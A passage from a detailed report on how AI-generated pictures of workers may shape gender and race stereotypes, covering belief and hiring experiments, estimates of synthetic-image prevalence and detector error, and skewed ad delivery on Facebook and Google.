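It also looks odd that a page with equal numbers of women and men led people to hire the woman 64% of the time. The forced choice may be part of the reason, because someone whose estimate of the share of women rises from 45% to 51% has barely changed their mind but will switch answers. The design could have contributed too. Most participants saw mostly male pages for some jobs and balanced pages for others, and answered questions about men and women before and after each page, so some would have guessed what the study was about.

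Vlasceanu and Amodio calculate that about two thirds of the effect on hiring came from changes in people's ideas about who typically does the job. This is plausible, but people reported these ideas shortly before choosing a candidate, and someone who has just said that a peruker is probably a man may pick the man to be consistent.

Because these experiments used obscure jobs, they could show that pictures can create an expectation where there was none and that people will act on it. But the obscure jobs are also the experiments' main limit. Participants remembered almost no cases of perukers, so under the updating formula a single page should move them far more than a page of nurses or engineers would. Participants also knew nothing about the candidates beyond a photograph, whereas a real employer has CVs, references and interviews to go on and faces consequences for hiring the wrong person.

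The effect might therefore matter most for new occupations, or for jobs that people know only from pictures. People are unlikely to have a firm idea of who does a job that is only a year old, and AI-generated images can easily give them one.

### Tests with synthetic images

The financial-manager experiment measured who looked most likely to hold a job, not whom people would hire. A simulated task by Alvero and colleagues comes closest to a hiring test with AI-generated pictures. People who had seen AI-generated applicants then rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interview.

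Another group in that experiment saw retouched photographs instead of AI-generated faces, and its judgements of the real candidates didn't drop. So experiments with ordinary photographs, even edited ones, can miss an effect that synthetic faces have. Attractiveness may explain the difference, because the researchers had picked very attractive AI faces. AI faces do tend to be more attractive than photographed ones. Human raters scored the faces from all 23 generators in the comparison higher, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. But none of this is evidence that synthetic pictures of male engineers make anyone less likely to hire a woman.

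As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to report whether AI-generated images of workers still affect viewers' beliefs or choices a day or more later. The closest is Sim and colleagues' ten-week retest, but they draw no conclusion from it about lasting effects.

Some other effects of AI seem to last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 47 people returned about two weeks after talking to a chatbot, and their moral judgements still showed its influence. This is weak evidence about images, because a chatbot can give reasons and answer objections in a way that a picture can't. But the study does show that a two-week follow-up is practical. Adding one to AlDahoul and colleagues' design would take little extra time, since the final question takes a few seconds to answer.

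### Pictures and career plans

Pictures may also affect people who might want the jobs shown. *Seeing Is Believing?* raised this concern about medical students. In a University of California article about the 2025 age study, Walsh raises it about children, who may absorb biased ideas about occupations such as doctor from the pictures they see.

The experiments in this section don't test whether images change people's own ambitions. Their participants were adults, many of them students, and the researchers asked about other people's jobs, not participants' own plans. Estimates of who holds a job can also change separately from ambitions. A girl who sees one picture of a female surgeon may decide that surgery is open to her without changing her guess about how many surgeons are women. Another may learn, correctly, that most engineers are men and still want to become an engineer. A shift in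 estimates is therefore weak evidence of a shift in ambitions, and finding no shift in estimates doesn't rule out a shift in ambitions.

Researchers could test directly for a lasting effect on decisions by giving some school classes careers material with skewed pictures and others the same material with balanced pictures, then comparing which subjects the pupils choose at the end of the year. They would need many classes, because parents, teachers and friends also influence those choices and the pictures would probably account for only a small part of the difference.

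## How much synthetic imagery people meet online

The effect of AI-generated images on society depends on how many people see outside experiments and what those images show. Discussions often confuse the number of images generated with the number posted or seen. The web agency's owner, for example, generated four pictures but posted only one. Researchers mostly measure prevalence, the share of images in a defined collection that are synthetic, because they can download posts and check them. Viewers' beliefs depend on exposure, the images a person actually sees, and platforms hold most of the data on that. Ranking can change exposure without changing prevalence, as in Meta's test of demoting synthetic posts.

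### Where the 15 billion figure comes from

A popular statistic, that people made 15 billion AI images in little more than a year, comes from Everypixel Journal's August 2023 blog post *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day*. It counts images generated, including pictures that nobody posted and only one person saw.

Very little of the total is a direct count. OpenAI had reported that people made over 2 million images a day with DALL·E 2, and Everypixel Journal extended this rate over 15 months to get 916 million. For Midjourney, it assumed 30 jobs per second, based on an outside estimate of 20 to 40, and counted each job as one image, which gave 964 million. A Midjourney job normally produced four images, so this figure may be far too low. Adobe had announced 1 billion images for its Firefly tool.

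The other 12.59 billion images, about 80% of the total, came from Stable Diffusion. Anyone can run this generator on their own computer, so nobody can count its output. Everypixel Journal estimated more than 11 billion of these images by applying Midjourney's usage trends to models that people had shared on three websites. Any error in the Midjourney estimate therefore affects most of the total.

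The blog post states these limits, but later accounts often omit them. PetaPixel's *AI Has Taken One Year to Produce as Many Images as Photographers* (2023) compared the 15 billion images with the output of photography's first 150 years. Everypixel Journal later corrected an error in its own comparison with photography. As of late 2026, the 15 billion figure is a rough guess more than three years old.

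The widely reported 2026 estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated are about text. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has produced around half of online articles since about January 2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language webpages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. Pew analysed only the body text, so its figures don't measure how many of the pictures on those pages are synthetic.

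### Election posts on X

Even on a single platform, the share of text that is AI-generated is a poor guide to the share of images. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, studied posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. Their text detector flagged 1.37% of posts as AI-generated. They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each of about 2.5 million images was AI-generated. It gave a usable answer for 90.5% of the images and classified 12.33% of those as AI-generated.

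About 23% of the users who posted pictures posted at least one that GPT-4o judged to be synthetic. According to the paper, 10% of image sharers posted 80% of the AI images. "Image sharers" must mean everyone who posted pictures, not only those who posted AI images. Some 88,000 accounts shared roughly 275,000 AI images. If a tenth of those accounts had posted 80% of the images, the other 79,000 would have shared about 55,000, which is less than one each.

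The 10% must therefore be a share of everyone who posted pictures. It comes to about 38,000 accounts, or over 40% of those that shared any AI image, and they averaged about six AI images each over three months. So the sharing was much less concentrated than the figure makes it seem.

Chen and colleagues also identified 128 "superspreaders", accounts that repeatedly got many retweets for AI images. Of these, 83% paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. The superspreaders were more likely than other sharers to behave like automated accounts. Of the 88 with a clear political affiliation, 64 leaned right.

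The researchers collected posts with election keywords, so the pictures probably show many candidates and few people in jobs such as accounting. The 12% figure applies only to that debate in those three months, not to X as a whole.

### How detector errors change the result

An AI detector misses some synthetic images and wrongly flags some real ones. The detection rate is the share of synthetic images that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of real images that it flags. Together they determine what a researcher observes:

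observed share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 96% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 4% of real ones. If it flags 12.33% of all images, the true share of synthetic images is (12.33 − 4) ÷ (96 − 4), or about 9%. Out of 10,000 images, 905 would be synthetic, and the detector would catch 869 of them. It would also flag 364 of the 9,095 real images, for a total of 1,233.

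False positives matter so much because most of the images are real. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the true share drops below 3%. A low detection rate has the opposite effect, as this table of true shares shows:

| False-positive rate | True share if the detector catches 96% | True share if the detector catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.8% | 20.6% |
| 4% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 4.7% |

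These error rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured GPT-4o's actual rates on the election posts. Chen and colleagues tested it on 2,400 other images and report an F1 score of 0.96. This score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged images that are synthetic, so neither error rate can be worked out from it alone. The test images were also fairly easy to classify. The synthetic ones came from a Reddit forum for DALL·E pictures, Midjourney's website and a collection of fake faces from Twitter, and the real ones from a general collection of web images. Political posts include many memes, screenshots and edited photographs, which are harder.

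Detectors do much worse on images like those. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X posts that users had reported as misleading. The detectors caught between 41% and 70% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the real ones. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, since the researchers labeled the images partly with another AI model, and a manual check agreed with the labels only a little over 90% of the time.

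GPT-4o wasn't among the six detectors, and its false-positive rate on the election posts must have been lower than theirs. It flagged only 12.33% of the images, whereas a detector that wrongly flags 15% of real images would flag about 15% of a collection with no synthetic images. But GPT-4o's false-positive rate could still have been 10% or 11%, so the data alone can't rule out that only a few per cent of the images were synthetic.

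Detectors also miss more synthetic images as generators improve. One of the six, Google's Gemma 3, caught 82% of the synthetic images from early 2023 but only 62% of those from late 2025, while the detectors' false-positive rates stayed roughly level. A researcher who used the same detector every year would therefore underestimate the growth in synthetic images.

Pew Research Center estimated its text detector's false-positive rate by running it on pages from 2021 and 2022, almost none of which could contain AI writing. The detector flagged about 1% of them. Someone could do the same for pictures by running GPT-4o on posts from the 2020 election. Chen and colleagues used posts from that election as examples of human writing for their text detector, but they don't report this check for images.

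### Search results on TikTok and Instagram

Other teams have judged the images by eye. In June 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues audited TikTok and Instagram for the research group AI Forensics (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). They used new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland to search for 13 hashtags: #trump, #zelensky, #history, #health, #pope and translations. Two people coded the top 30 results for each search. The team studied search results because personal feeds depend heavily on what the user has watched before.

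Synthetic images appeared in 344 of the 1,410 TikTok results (24%) and 19 of the 690 Instagram results (about 3%). The report's text gives 4.9% for Instagram, which doesn't match its own counts. The totals include posts that turned up in more than one search. Over 80% of the synthetic content looked photorealistic.

The synthetic share on TikTok varied widely by topic. It ranged from 18% to 40% for history hashtags, depending on the country and date, compared with 3% to 17% for health. TikTok posts are mostly short videos, whereas the experiments on beliefs used still pictures.

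Of 140 different synthetic TikTok videos, 121 came from what Stanusch and colleagues call "agentic AI accounts", meaning accounts whose last ten posts were all synthetic. Software need not run the account, so someone who made every video personally would also qualify. Some of these accounts repeat a single format, such as Donald Trump as a toddler. Others try whatever is popular, or combine AI-generated and stock footage with an AI voice-over. On Instagram, only 2 of the 13 different synthetic posts came from such accounts.

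About half of TikTok's synthetic content had no AI label or other disclosure (58% in the first round of searches and 41% in the second). On Instagram, 10 of the 13 posts had no label. TikTok's official label was visible in the app and on the website, and creators had added all but one of these labels. TikTok also accepted a hashtag as disclosure, but users often had to expand a long description to find it. Instagram's label didn't appear on its website, and in the app users often had to tap again to see it.

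### Four platforms in August 2026

The labels had improved a year later, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). Instagram's labels now appeared on its website. The researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using 15 keywords on subjects such as war, floods and Trump, and five about AI itself. They also made 17 files with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them to the platforms and checked for labels a day later.

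| Platform | Posts with an AI label (15 general keywords) | Labels visible without opening the description | Test uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 60% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 11% | 100% | 10 of 17 |
| X | 1% | 100% | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5% | 82% | 5 of 8 |

The first column doesn't show how common synthetic images are. X labelled fewer than half of the test uploads and doesn't explicitly require creators to label synthetic images, so its 1% may reflect its labelling more than its posts. Most of the test files contained hidden markers identifying them as AI-generated, so they were among the easier uploads to detect. The platforms also removed many of those markers during uploading, which makes an image harder to recognise as AI-generated if someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

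Rijsbosch and colleagues coded 500 of the posts by hand to measure prevalence. Of the 400 they had found with general keywords, 43 (11%) were deepfakes. They used the EU's broad definition, which leaves out cartoons and obviously impossible scenes, so the share of all synthetic images was higher. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes had a platform label.

The researchers warn that these are not platform-wide rates. Their count is probably also too low for the kinds of post they sampled, because they coded an image as synthetic only when they saw clear signs of it. Five posts they classed as genuine or unclear carried an AI label from the platform. Hand-coding may be least reliable for the most realistic pictures, as Pavão's game suggests.

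### From posts to views

Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at how many views the deepfakes in their sample received. Among the posts that they found with AI keywords and that had view data, the median was 160,000 views and the average was 8 million. The average was 50 times the median, which means that a few posts got most of the views. Two platforms with the same share of synthetic posts could therefore expose their users to very different amounts of synthetic content.

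These posts weren't typical, because the researchers collected what the platforms were recommending. They don't give view counts for the other posts in the sample, so readers can't tell whether deepfakes got more or fewer views than real footage.

An earlier count of views has a similar problem. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) found 556 posts with synthetic images or videos that together had over 1.5 billion views between December 2022 and September 2023, or about 2.7 million per post. But the study found the posts through Community Notes, a system in which X users add context to posts they consider misleading. Posts that hardly anyone sees are unlikely to get a note.

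Chrysidis and colleagues used the same system to compare synthetic images with other misleading ones. AI images' share of the most popular 1% of image posts was 1.56 times their share of all image posts in the data. The researchers measured popularity as the total of likes, reposts and replies, and the AI images got relatively more likes and less discussion. This is evidence that misleading AI images attract more engagement than misleading photographs. It may not apply to images that involve no claim anyone would dispute, such as a picture of a developer on a company's page.

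Other measures of engagement show smaller or mixed effects. Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users sent synthetic posts to other people about 1.15 times as often as non-synthetic posts. *The Meme Is the Message*, a study of 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US election, found that whether an image was a meme predicted engagement better than whether it was AI-generated, although AI-generated memes got an additional boost.

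AI-generated images were the least popular kind of image in a study of five Reddit forums, including r/politics, r/conspiracy and r/deepfakes. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) analysed 5,660 image posts from these forums. They grouped posts of the same image into 1,804 chains of reposts, called cascades, and used software to flag AI-generated images and misinformation.

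| What the software flagged | Average score of a post | Average posts per cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.3 |
| AI-generated only | 1,809 | 5.1 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.6 |
| Both | 22,991 | 27.0 |

Posts with only the AI flag scored less than a third as high as ordinary pictures, but people reposted their images more often. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that AI images and misinformation spread furthest together. They also found that the number of AI-flagged posts in a cascade was one of the best predictors of how far it spread. This is partly circular, because a cascade with 27 copies of a flagged image can have up to 27 flags.

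According to the paper's introduction, AI images reach more forums. But in its results, cascades with only the AI flag stayed within a single forum, while those with both flags occasionally reached a second.

The AI flags are doubtful. The software was right on 91% of test images, but the test included only 109 images. The AI-flagged posts without misinformation were on average 1,313 days old. The paper is from 2025, so the average post dates from around 2021 or early 2022, before Stable Diffusion's release. Some of the flagged images may be face-swaps made with older methods, but many are probably real pictures that the software mislabeled. The Reddit results are therefore weak evidence about images from text-to-image generators.

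### Stock libraries, image search and advertising

Political posts are an unlikely place to find pictures of accountants. Stock-photo libraries hold many more of them.

The best-documented case is Adobe Stock. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports counts by the photographer Robert Kneschke. In May 2023 the library had 8.5 million AI images, or 2.5% of the total. By April 2025 it had 313 million AI images and 342 million others, so about 48% were AI-generated. Adobe disputed the percentage in a statement to PetaPixel but gave no other number. In a thread on Adobe's forum, *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a user also put the share at about 48%, without giving a source. Customers can filter out AI images, though another user complained in March 2026 that many still got through.

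A library's contents are a poor guide to what its customers choose. Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month in early 2025, and contributors reported that it was rejecting many others as too similar to existing ones. A hundred near-identical pictures of a smiling engineer add a hundred to the count even if customers download only one. Download figures for searches such as "engineer" or "nurse" would be more useful, but Kneschke's counts don't include downloads.

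There appears to be no comparable measurement for image search engines or online advertising as of late 2026. This is a serious gap because Guilbeault and colleagues' Google pictures predate the wide use of image generators. If synthetic pictures now make up a large part of the results for "surgeon" or "software developer", people who search for those jobs may see a different mix from the one the researchers measured.

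### Who appears in the pictures

None of these circulation studies reports who appeared in which role. Chen and colleagues recorded the politics of the leading accounts, Stanusch and colleagues recorded topics and photorealism, and Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded whether a picture could pass as real. Chauhan and colleagues used software that detected whether an image contained people, but not what they were doing. So nobody can yet say how many synthetic images of surgeons or developers people see online, or how many of the surgeons and developers shown are men.

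The numbers from earlier sections allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Let a be the synthetic share of all the pictures of workers that people see. Then:

share of men seen = (1 − a) × share of men in ordinary pictures + a × share of men in synthetic pictures

Men made up about 57.5% of the people in Google's pictures of occupations and 82.1% of those in pictures Midjourney made from prompts that named the job. If a tenth of the pictures people see are synthetic, the overall share of men rises to 60%. If half are, it rises to 70%. The two studies covered different occupations, and other generators are less skewed than Midjourney, so these estimates indicate only the scale of the effect. They also depend on synthetic pictures replacing ordinary ones with an average mix of men and women.

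Researchers could use existing methods to measure how often people see AI-generated images of men and women in particular jobs. They would collect posts about work instead of war and elections, code each picture for signs of AI, the job shown and the worker's apparent gender, and weight the results by views.

Even if a high share of pictures are synthetic, each person might see few synthetic ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees 300 pictures a day, of which 2% show a person in a recognisable job, and that a tenth of those are synthetic. That person would see six pictures of workers a day, and about four synthetic ones a week. At that rate, they would need 80 days to see as many AI-generated workers as Sim and colleagues' participants saw in one sitting.

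## Who is shown which images

The 80-day estimate is for an average person, but platforms don't give everyone the same feed. A skew can grow or shrink without anyone intending it when the creator chooses among several outputs, when the platform predicts who will respond, or when the ranking or advertising system distributes views.

### Picking one picture

The owner of the web agency got four pictures of young men, so the post would have shown a man whichever one the owner chose. All-male sets are the usual result with a generator as skewed as Stable Diffusion XL. Women appear in 2% of its developer pictures, so if each picture is an independent draw, a set of four includes at least one woman only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴). If women appeared in 20% of the pictures, roughly their real share of developers in the US workforce, that figure would be 59%.

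If a generator matched the workforce, the user's choices would therefore have much more effect on who appears in posts. Someone who posted a woman whenever one was available would show women in 59% of posts, almost three times the generator's own rate, while someone who did the same with men would show women in fewer than 1%. With Stable Diffusion XL, even a user who always preferred a woman would show one in only 8% of posts, unless they rewrote the prompt.

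In the preregistered experiments of *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, Gao, Xia and Zhong found that people's choice of pictures depended on their existing biases as well as on what was available. Users can therefore add to the generator's skew as well as pass it on. Awareness of AI stereotypes didn't stop people from choosing harmless ones, but it could lead them to correct their choices when a stereotype seemed harmful. Most users would probably see nothing harmful in a picture of a young male developer, so a warning might change little in that case.

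*Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) is a content analysis of AI images posted in a public Facebook group. As its title indicates, the images tended to show stereotypes. But posted images reflect both the generator and users' choices, so a count of posts can't separate the two influences.

### How ranking changes the mix

Suppose people post 100 pictures of workers, and 70 match a stereotype. If those 70 get 150 views each and the other 30 get 100 each, the stereotypical pictures receive 10,500 of the 13,500 views, or 78%. If the stereotypical pictures get only 70 views each, their share falls to 62%.

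In general:

share of views = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

Here s is the share of available pictures that are stereotypical, and r is the ratio of views per stereotypical picture to views per other picture. The platform's algorithm amplifies stereotypes when it pushes r above 1 and suppresses them when it pushes r below 1.

The same formula works for the user's choice, and the combined effect of separate steps is the product of their multipliers. If users are 1.5 times as likely to post a given picture when it is stereotypical, and the ranking system then gives such posts 0.7 times the views, the combined multiplier is 1.05. If 70% of the generated pictures are stereotypical, then 71% of the views go to stereotypical pictures. A study of either step alone would have found a large effect, even though viewers see almost the same mix that the generator produced.

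A ranking system can produce an r other than 1 without any rule about gender. It learns from past behaviour which posts people click on, like or linger over. If viewers linger slightly longer on pictures that match their expectations, the system will give those pictures more views. But a picture of a female welder may also catch the eye because it is unexpected, and the same system would then favour counter-stereotypical pictures. So we can't tell from theory alone whether r is above or below 1.

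The average can also stay the same while different people see very different images. For example, a platform might have two equally large audiences, one that sees 80% men in pictures of developers and one that sees 20%. The average is 50%, the same as if both audiences saw equal numbers of men and women.

If viewers in both audiences start by estimating that 60% of developers are men, based on 20 remembered cases, and then see ten pictures, the updating formula from the learning view gives new estimates of 67% for the first audience and 47% for the second. The average is 57%, the same as if everyone had seen five men and five women. A researcher who measured only average exposure or average beliefs would miss the 20-point gap between the audiences.

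### How a picture changes an advert's audience

Most of the evidence on who sees which images comes from adverts, because anyone can buy one on Facebook and get a report on the age and gender of the people who saw it. Ordinary posts are much harder for outsiders to study.

Whenever Facebook has space for an advert, it holds an automatic auction among the adverts whose target audience includes that user. According to Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, each advert's score was:

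total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a particular user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click a link. The advertiser normally sets a budget and lets Facebook place the bids.

An auction can turn a small difference in predicted click rates into a large difference in who sees an advert. Suppose two advertisers each bid $1 per click, and their adverts have equal quality scores. Facebook predicts that 1.2% of men and 1.0% of women will click on the first advert, and that 1.1% of each group will click on the second. The first advert then wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Real adverts compete with many others of varying strength, so the split is rarely this complete.

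Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that an advert's picture could largely determine whether Facebook showed it to men or women. They ran hundreds of adverts, including one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, which had the same budget and no gender targeting. When the adverts had only a web link and a blank picture, the audience was 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% male for cosmetics. Adding the headline and text made little difference. After the researchers added the pictures, the audience was 91% male for bodybuilding and 5% male for cosmetics.

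In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after the adverts had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender split had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so viewers' reactions probably didn't cause the reversal.

To test whether Facebook's software was analysing the pictures in adverts, Ali and colleagues made some pictures about 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the image data. Among US users generally, men made up about 60% of the audience for adverts with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interest, compared with about 45% for those of stereotypically female interest. The visible versions had nearly the same results. Facebook was therefore sorting the adverts by their pictures before anyone could react to them.

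The budget also affected who saw an advert. Men made up over 55% of the same advert's audience on a very low budget and under 45% on a high one, probably because women cost more to reach, so low bids lose more of the auctions to show them adverts. A small employer and a large one could therefore show the same picture to different audiences.

Ali and colleagues also ran realistic job adverts with identical targeting. The audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The adverts differed in their text and links as well as their pictures, so the results don't isolate the effect of the image. They do show how people could end up seeing mostly adverts for jobs that fit a stereotype about them.

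### Changing only the person shown

Pictures of a bodybuilder and of make-up differ in many ways, but Kaplan and colleagues tested adverts in which only the person pictured changed. They began with 100 stock photos, each placed in an otherwise identical advert for a career guide. There were five photos for each combination of two genders, two racial groups (Black and white) and five age groups.

Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records that include self-reported race. They targeted one copy of each advert at white voters in Florida and Black voters in North Carolina, and a second copy at Black voters in Florida and white voters in North Carolina. The researchers could then tell a viewer's race from their state, and they combined the results from both copies to cancel out differences between the states.

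Adverts with photos of Black people reached audiences that were on average 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for adverts with photos of white people. Both figures are above half, even though the target lists were balanced by race, because groups differ in how much they use Facebook and how much they cost to reach. Only the difference between the two figures can therefore be attributed to the photos.

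Stock photos also vary in clothing, lighting and expression. To remove those differences, Kaplan and colleagues used StyleGAN, an older kind of AI system that generates portraits but doesn't take written prompts. This let them change a synthetic person's apparent race, gender or age and keep the rest of the picture nearly the same. Adverts with synthetic Black adults reached audiences that were 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for synthetic white adults. So differences in clothes or backgrounds probably didn't cause the earlier gap, and Facebook's system responded to synthetic faces much as it did to photographs.

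The researchers then put synthetic faces into 88 job adverts. The skews were smaller than in the career-guide adverts but still statistically significant. In one pair, the audience was 56% white for the advert showing a white person and 29% white for the one showing a Black person. They chose this pair as an illustration, so the typical gap may be smaller.

These two adverts are a real case of two audiences seeing different mixes of images. If the adverts got equal numbers of views, half of all views were of the Black worker, but the share was 34% among white viewers (29 ÷ (56 + 29)) and 62% among Black viewers (71 ÷ (44 + 71)). An employer who uses a picture of a Black worker to challenge a stereotype may therefore reach fewer of the white viewers who hold it. On the learning view, the picture would have changed those viewers' beliefs the most.

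There was no comparable split by gender. Stock photos of women reached audiences that were 50.5% female, and photos of men reached audiences that were 53.2% female. The gender makeup of audiences varied more with the age of the person pictured. Photos of teenage girls reached audiences that were only 43% female, while those of elderly women reached audiences that were 58% female. Pictures of younger women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over, so the system was evidently not just matching people with pictures of people like themselves.

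Both audits show how Facebook divided views between groups, not whether it gave one kind of picture more views overall. The researchers gave the adverts they compared equal budgets, which largely fixed how many views each could get.

### What Meta changed

Facebook's advertising system has changed since these experiments, largely because of lawsuits. After a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the company stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age or gender. Kaplan and colleagues point out that this left more of the choice of audience to the delivery system.

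The US Department of Justice later sued over the delivery system too, and Meta, Facebook's owner, settled in 2022. Meta agreed to introduce a Variance Reduction System for housing adverts and voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the system works. If men make up a larger share of an advert's actual audience than of its eligible audience, the system adjusts bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women.

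For two groups, "variance" here means the difference between a group's share of the advert's views and its share of the eligible audience's views of all adverts, not the usual statistical measure. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's views but 40% of the advert's, the variance is 10%. The settlement required gender variance to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and variance by estimated race to be 10% or less for 81% of them.

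Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and declared one advert in each pair as housing to switch the system on. The adverts were for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta requires real housing adverts to carry the declaration. Without the system, race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the system on, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was already low in most pairs.

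The voluntary extension to jobs and credit appeared to have much less effect. The researchers tested it with only the hair-product advert, repeated on three audiences. The undeclared advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black. Declaring it as housing lowered that share to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible share, but declaring it as employment or credit lowered it only to 55–60%. One advert is weak evidence about job adverts in general, but job adverts are the category most likely to include pictures of workers.

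Across the 36 pairs, adverts with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In several tests of the hair-product advert, the audience became more equal, but both groups being compared saw the advert less.

Imana and colleagues also criticise how the settlement measures success. It counts views, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. It also gives every advert above the minimum size the same weight. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. A company could therefore meet the 81% target for race without correcting the adverts that receive most of the views, although there is no evidence that Meta has done this.

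Even a perfect version of the system would fix only part of the problem. If every advert reached the same mix of people, Black and white users would see the same pictures, but those pictures could still be 82% male. The system also doesn't cover ordinary posts, or a software company's advert that happens to show a developer.

Delivery can also be skewed on platforms other than Meta and for adverts without pictures. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted an audience that was half women, but from April to November 2024 the adverts went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male. The researchers reduced the skew by splitting the budget into separate campaigns, including one that could reach users whose gender Google hadn't inferred. This cost less than targeting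 everyone by gender. Imana and colleagues also found that splitting the budget reached more people at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

These later audits show that ad delivery could still be skewed in 2024 and 2025, and that platforms or advertisers can reduce the skew. But neither audit repeated Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, which used pictures that differed only in the person shown, so the size of that effect today is unknown.

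### Meta's test of demoting synthetic accounts

Ordinary posts in a feed work differently from adverts because nobody bids for their place. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, describes the best-documented intervention in these feeds.

A small AI model trained to recognise AI-generated posts found 85% of the synthetic posts in a test set from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and 89% of the posts it flagged were synthetic. These figures are probably too high, because the test labels came mostly from signs such as the word "Midjourney" in a caption or comment. A realistic AI picture that nobody had identified would therefore count as real.

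Meta then ran the detector on every post with more than 500 views, which came to millions a day. It used the results to identify accounts with an excessive share of AI-generated posts. It exempted accounts with high engagement and demoted the rest, but only in recommendations to new users and "marginal" users (presumably people who rarely use the platform). A randomised comparison group kept the old recommendations.

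After six weeks, views among marginal users were 0.21% higher than in the comparison group, or about two extra views per thousand. Sessions by young adults rose by 0.22% worldwide. The increase in views was statistically significant, but Yang and colleagues don't give a confidence interval for either result.

This is direct evidence that a platform can demote synthetic accounts without losing engagement, at least among occasional users. It counts against the idea that companies always profit from promoting AI images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the change improved users' experience, but a rise in views doesn't establish that, because people might also view more posts when they have to scroll further to find something they like.

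The exemption could also have left most exposure to synthetic posts in place. If exempt accounts received 80% of the views of synthetic posts, halving the views of such posts from all other accounts would reduce the total by only 10%, and only for the users in the test. Yang and colleagues don't report how much less synthetic content people saw or how many accounts Meta demoted.

The test didn't examine stereotypes. Whether demotion reduces them depends on what replaces the demoted posts. In the earlier figures, men made up 82.1% of the workers in Midjourney's pictures and 57.5% in Google's. If demotion cut the synthetic share of worker pictures from 10% to 9%, and pictures like Google's replaced ones like Midjourney's, the overall share of men would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the replacements were as skewed as the demoted pictures, it wouldn't fall.

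### Amplified or suppressed?

Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* thought that algorithms promoted AI-generated content because it was novel, striking or likely to attract engagement. The interviews are evidence of what the teenagers believed, not of how platforms rank content, because they couldn't see what had been left out of their feeds.

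Stanusch and colleagues discuss a related claim by the news site 404 Media that creators of cheap AI content "brute force" the algorithms by posting huge numbers of items, hoping a few go viral. By increasing supply, this tactic could fill feeds with AI images even if r were 1, or below 1 if creators produced synthetic posts faster than the platform demoted them. Platforms have tried to limit the tactic. YouTube, for example, updated its rules in July 2025 to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos.

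None of this shows whether stereotypical synthetic images get more views than other synthetic images. Whether a platform promotes or demotes AI content as a whole, it could still favour either stereotypical or unusual images within that content.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the multiplier comes from a set of adverts with ordinary photos. In *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), a field experiment, researchers ran adverts whose photos showed either a light or a dark complexion, and turned Meta's automatic budget optimisation on or off. These are the results for one campaign:

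| Photo | Budget share, optimisation off | Budget share, optimisation on | Likes per person reached, optimisation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light complexion, uncropped | 25% | 66% | 26.2% |
| Light complexion, cropped | 25% | 17% | 27.2% |
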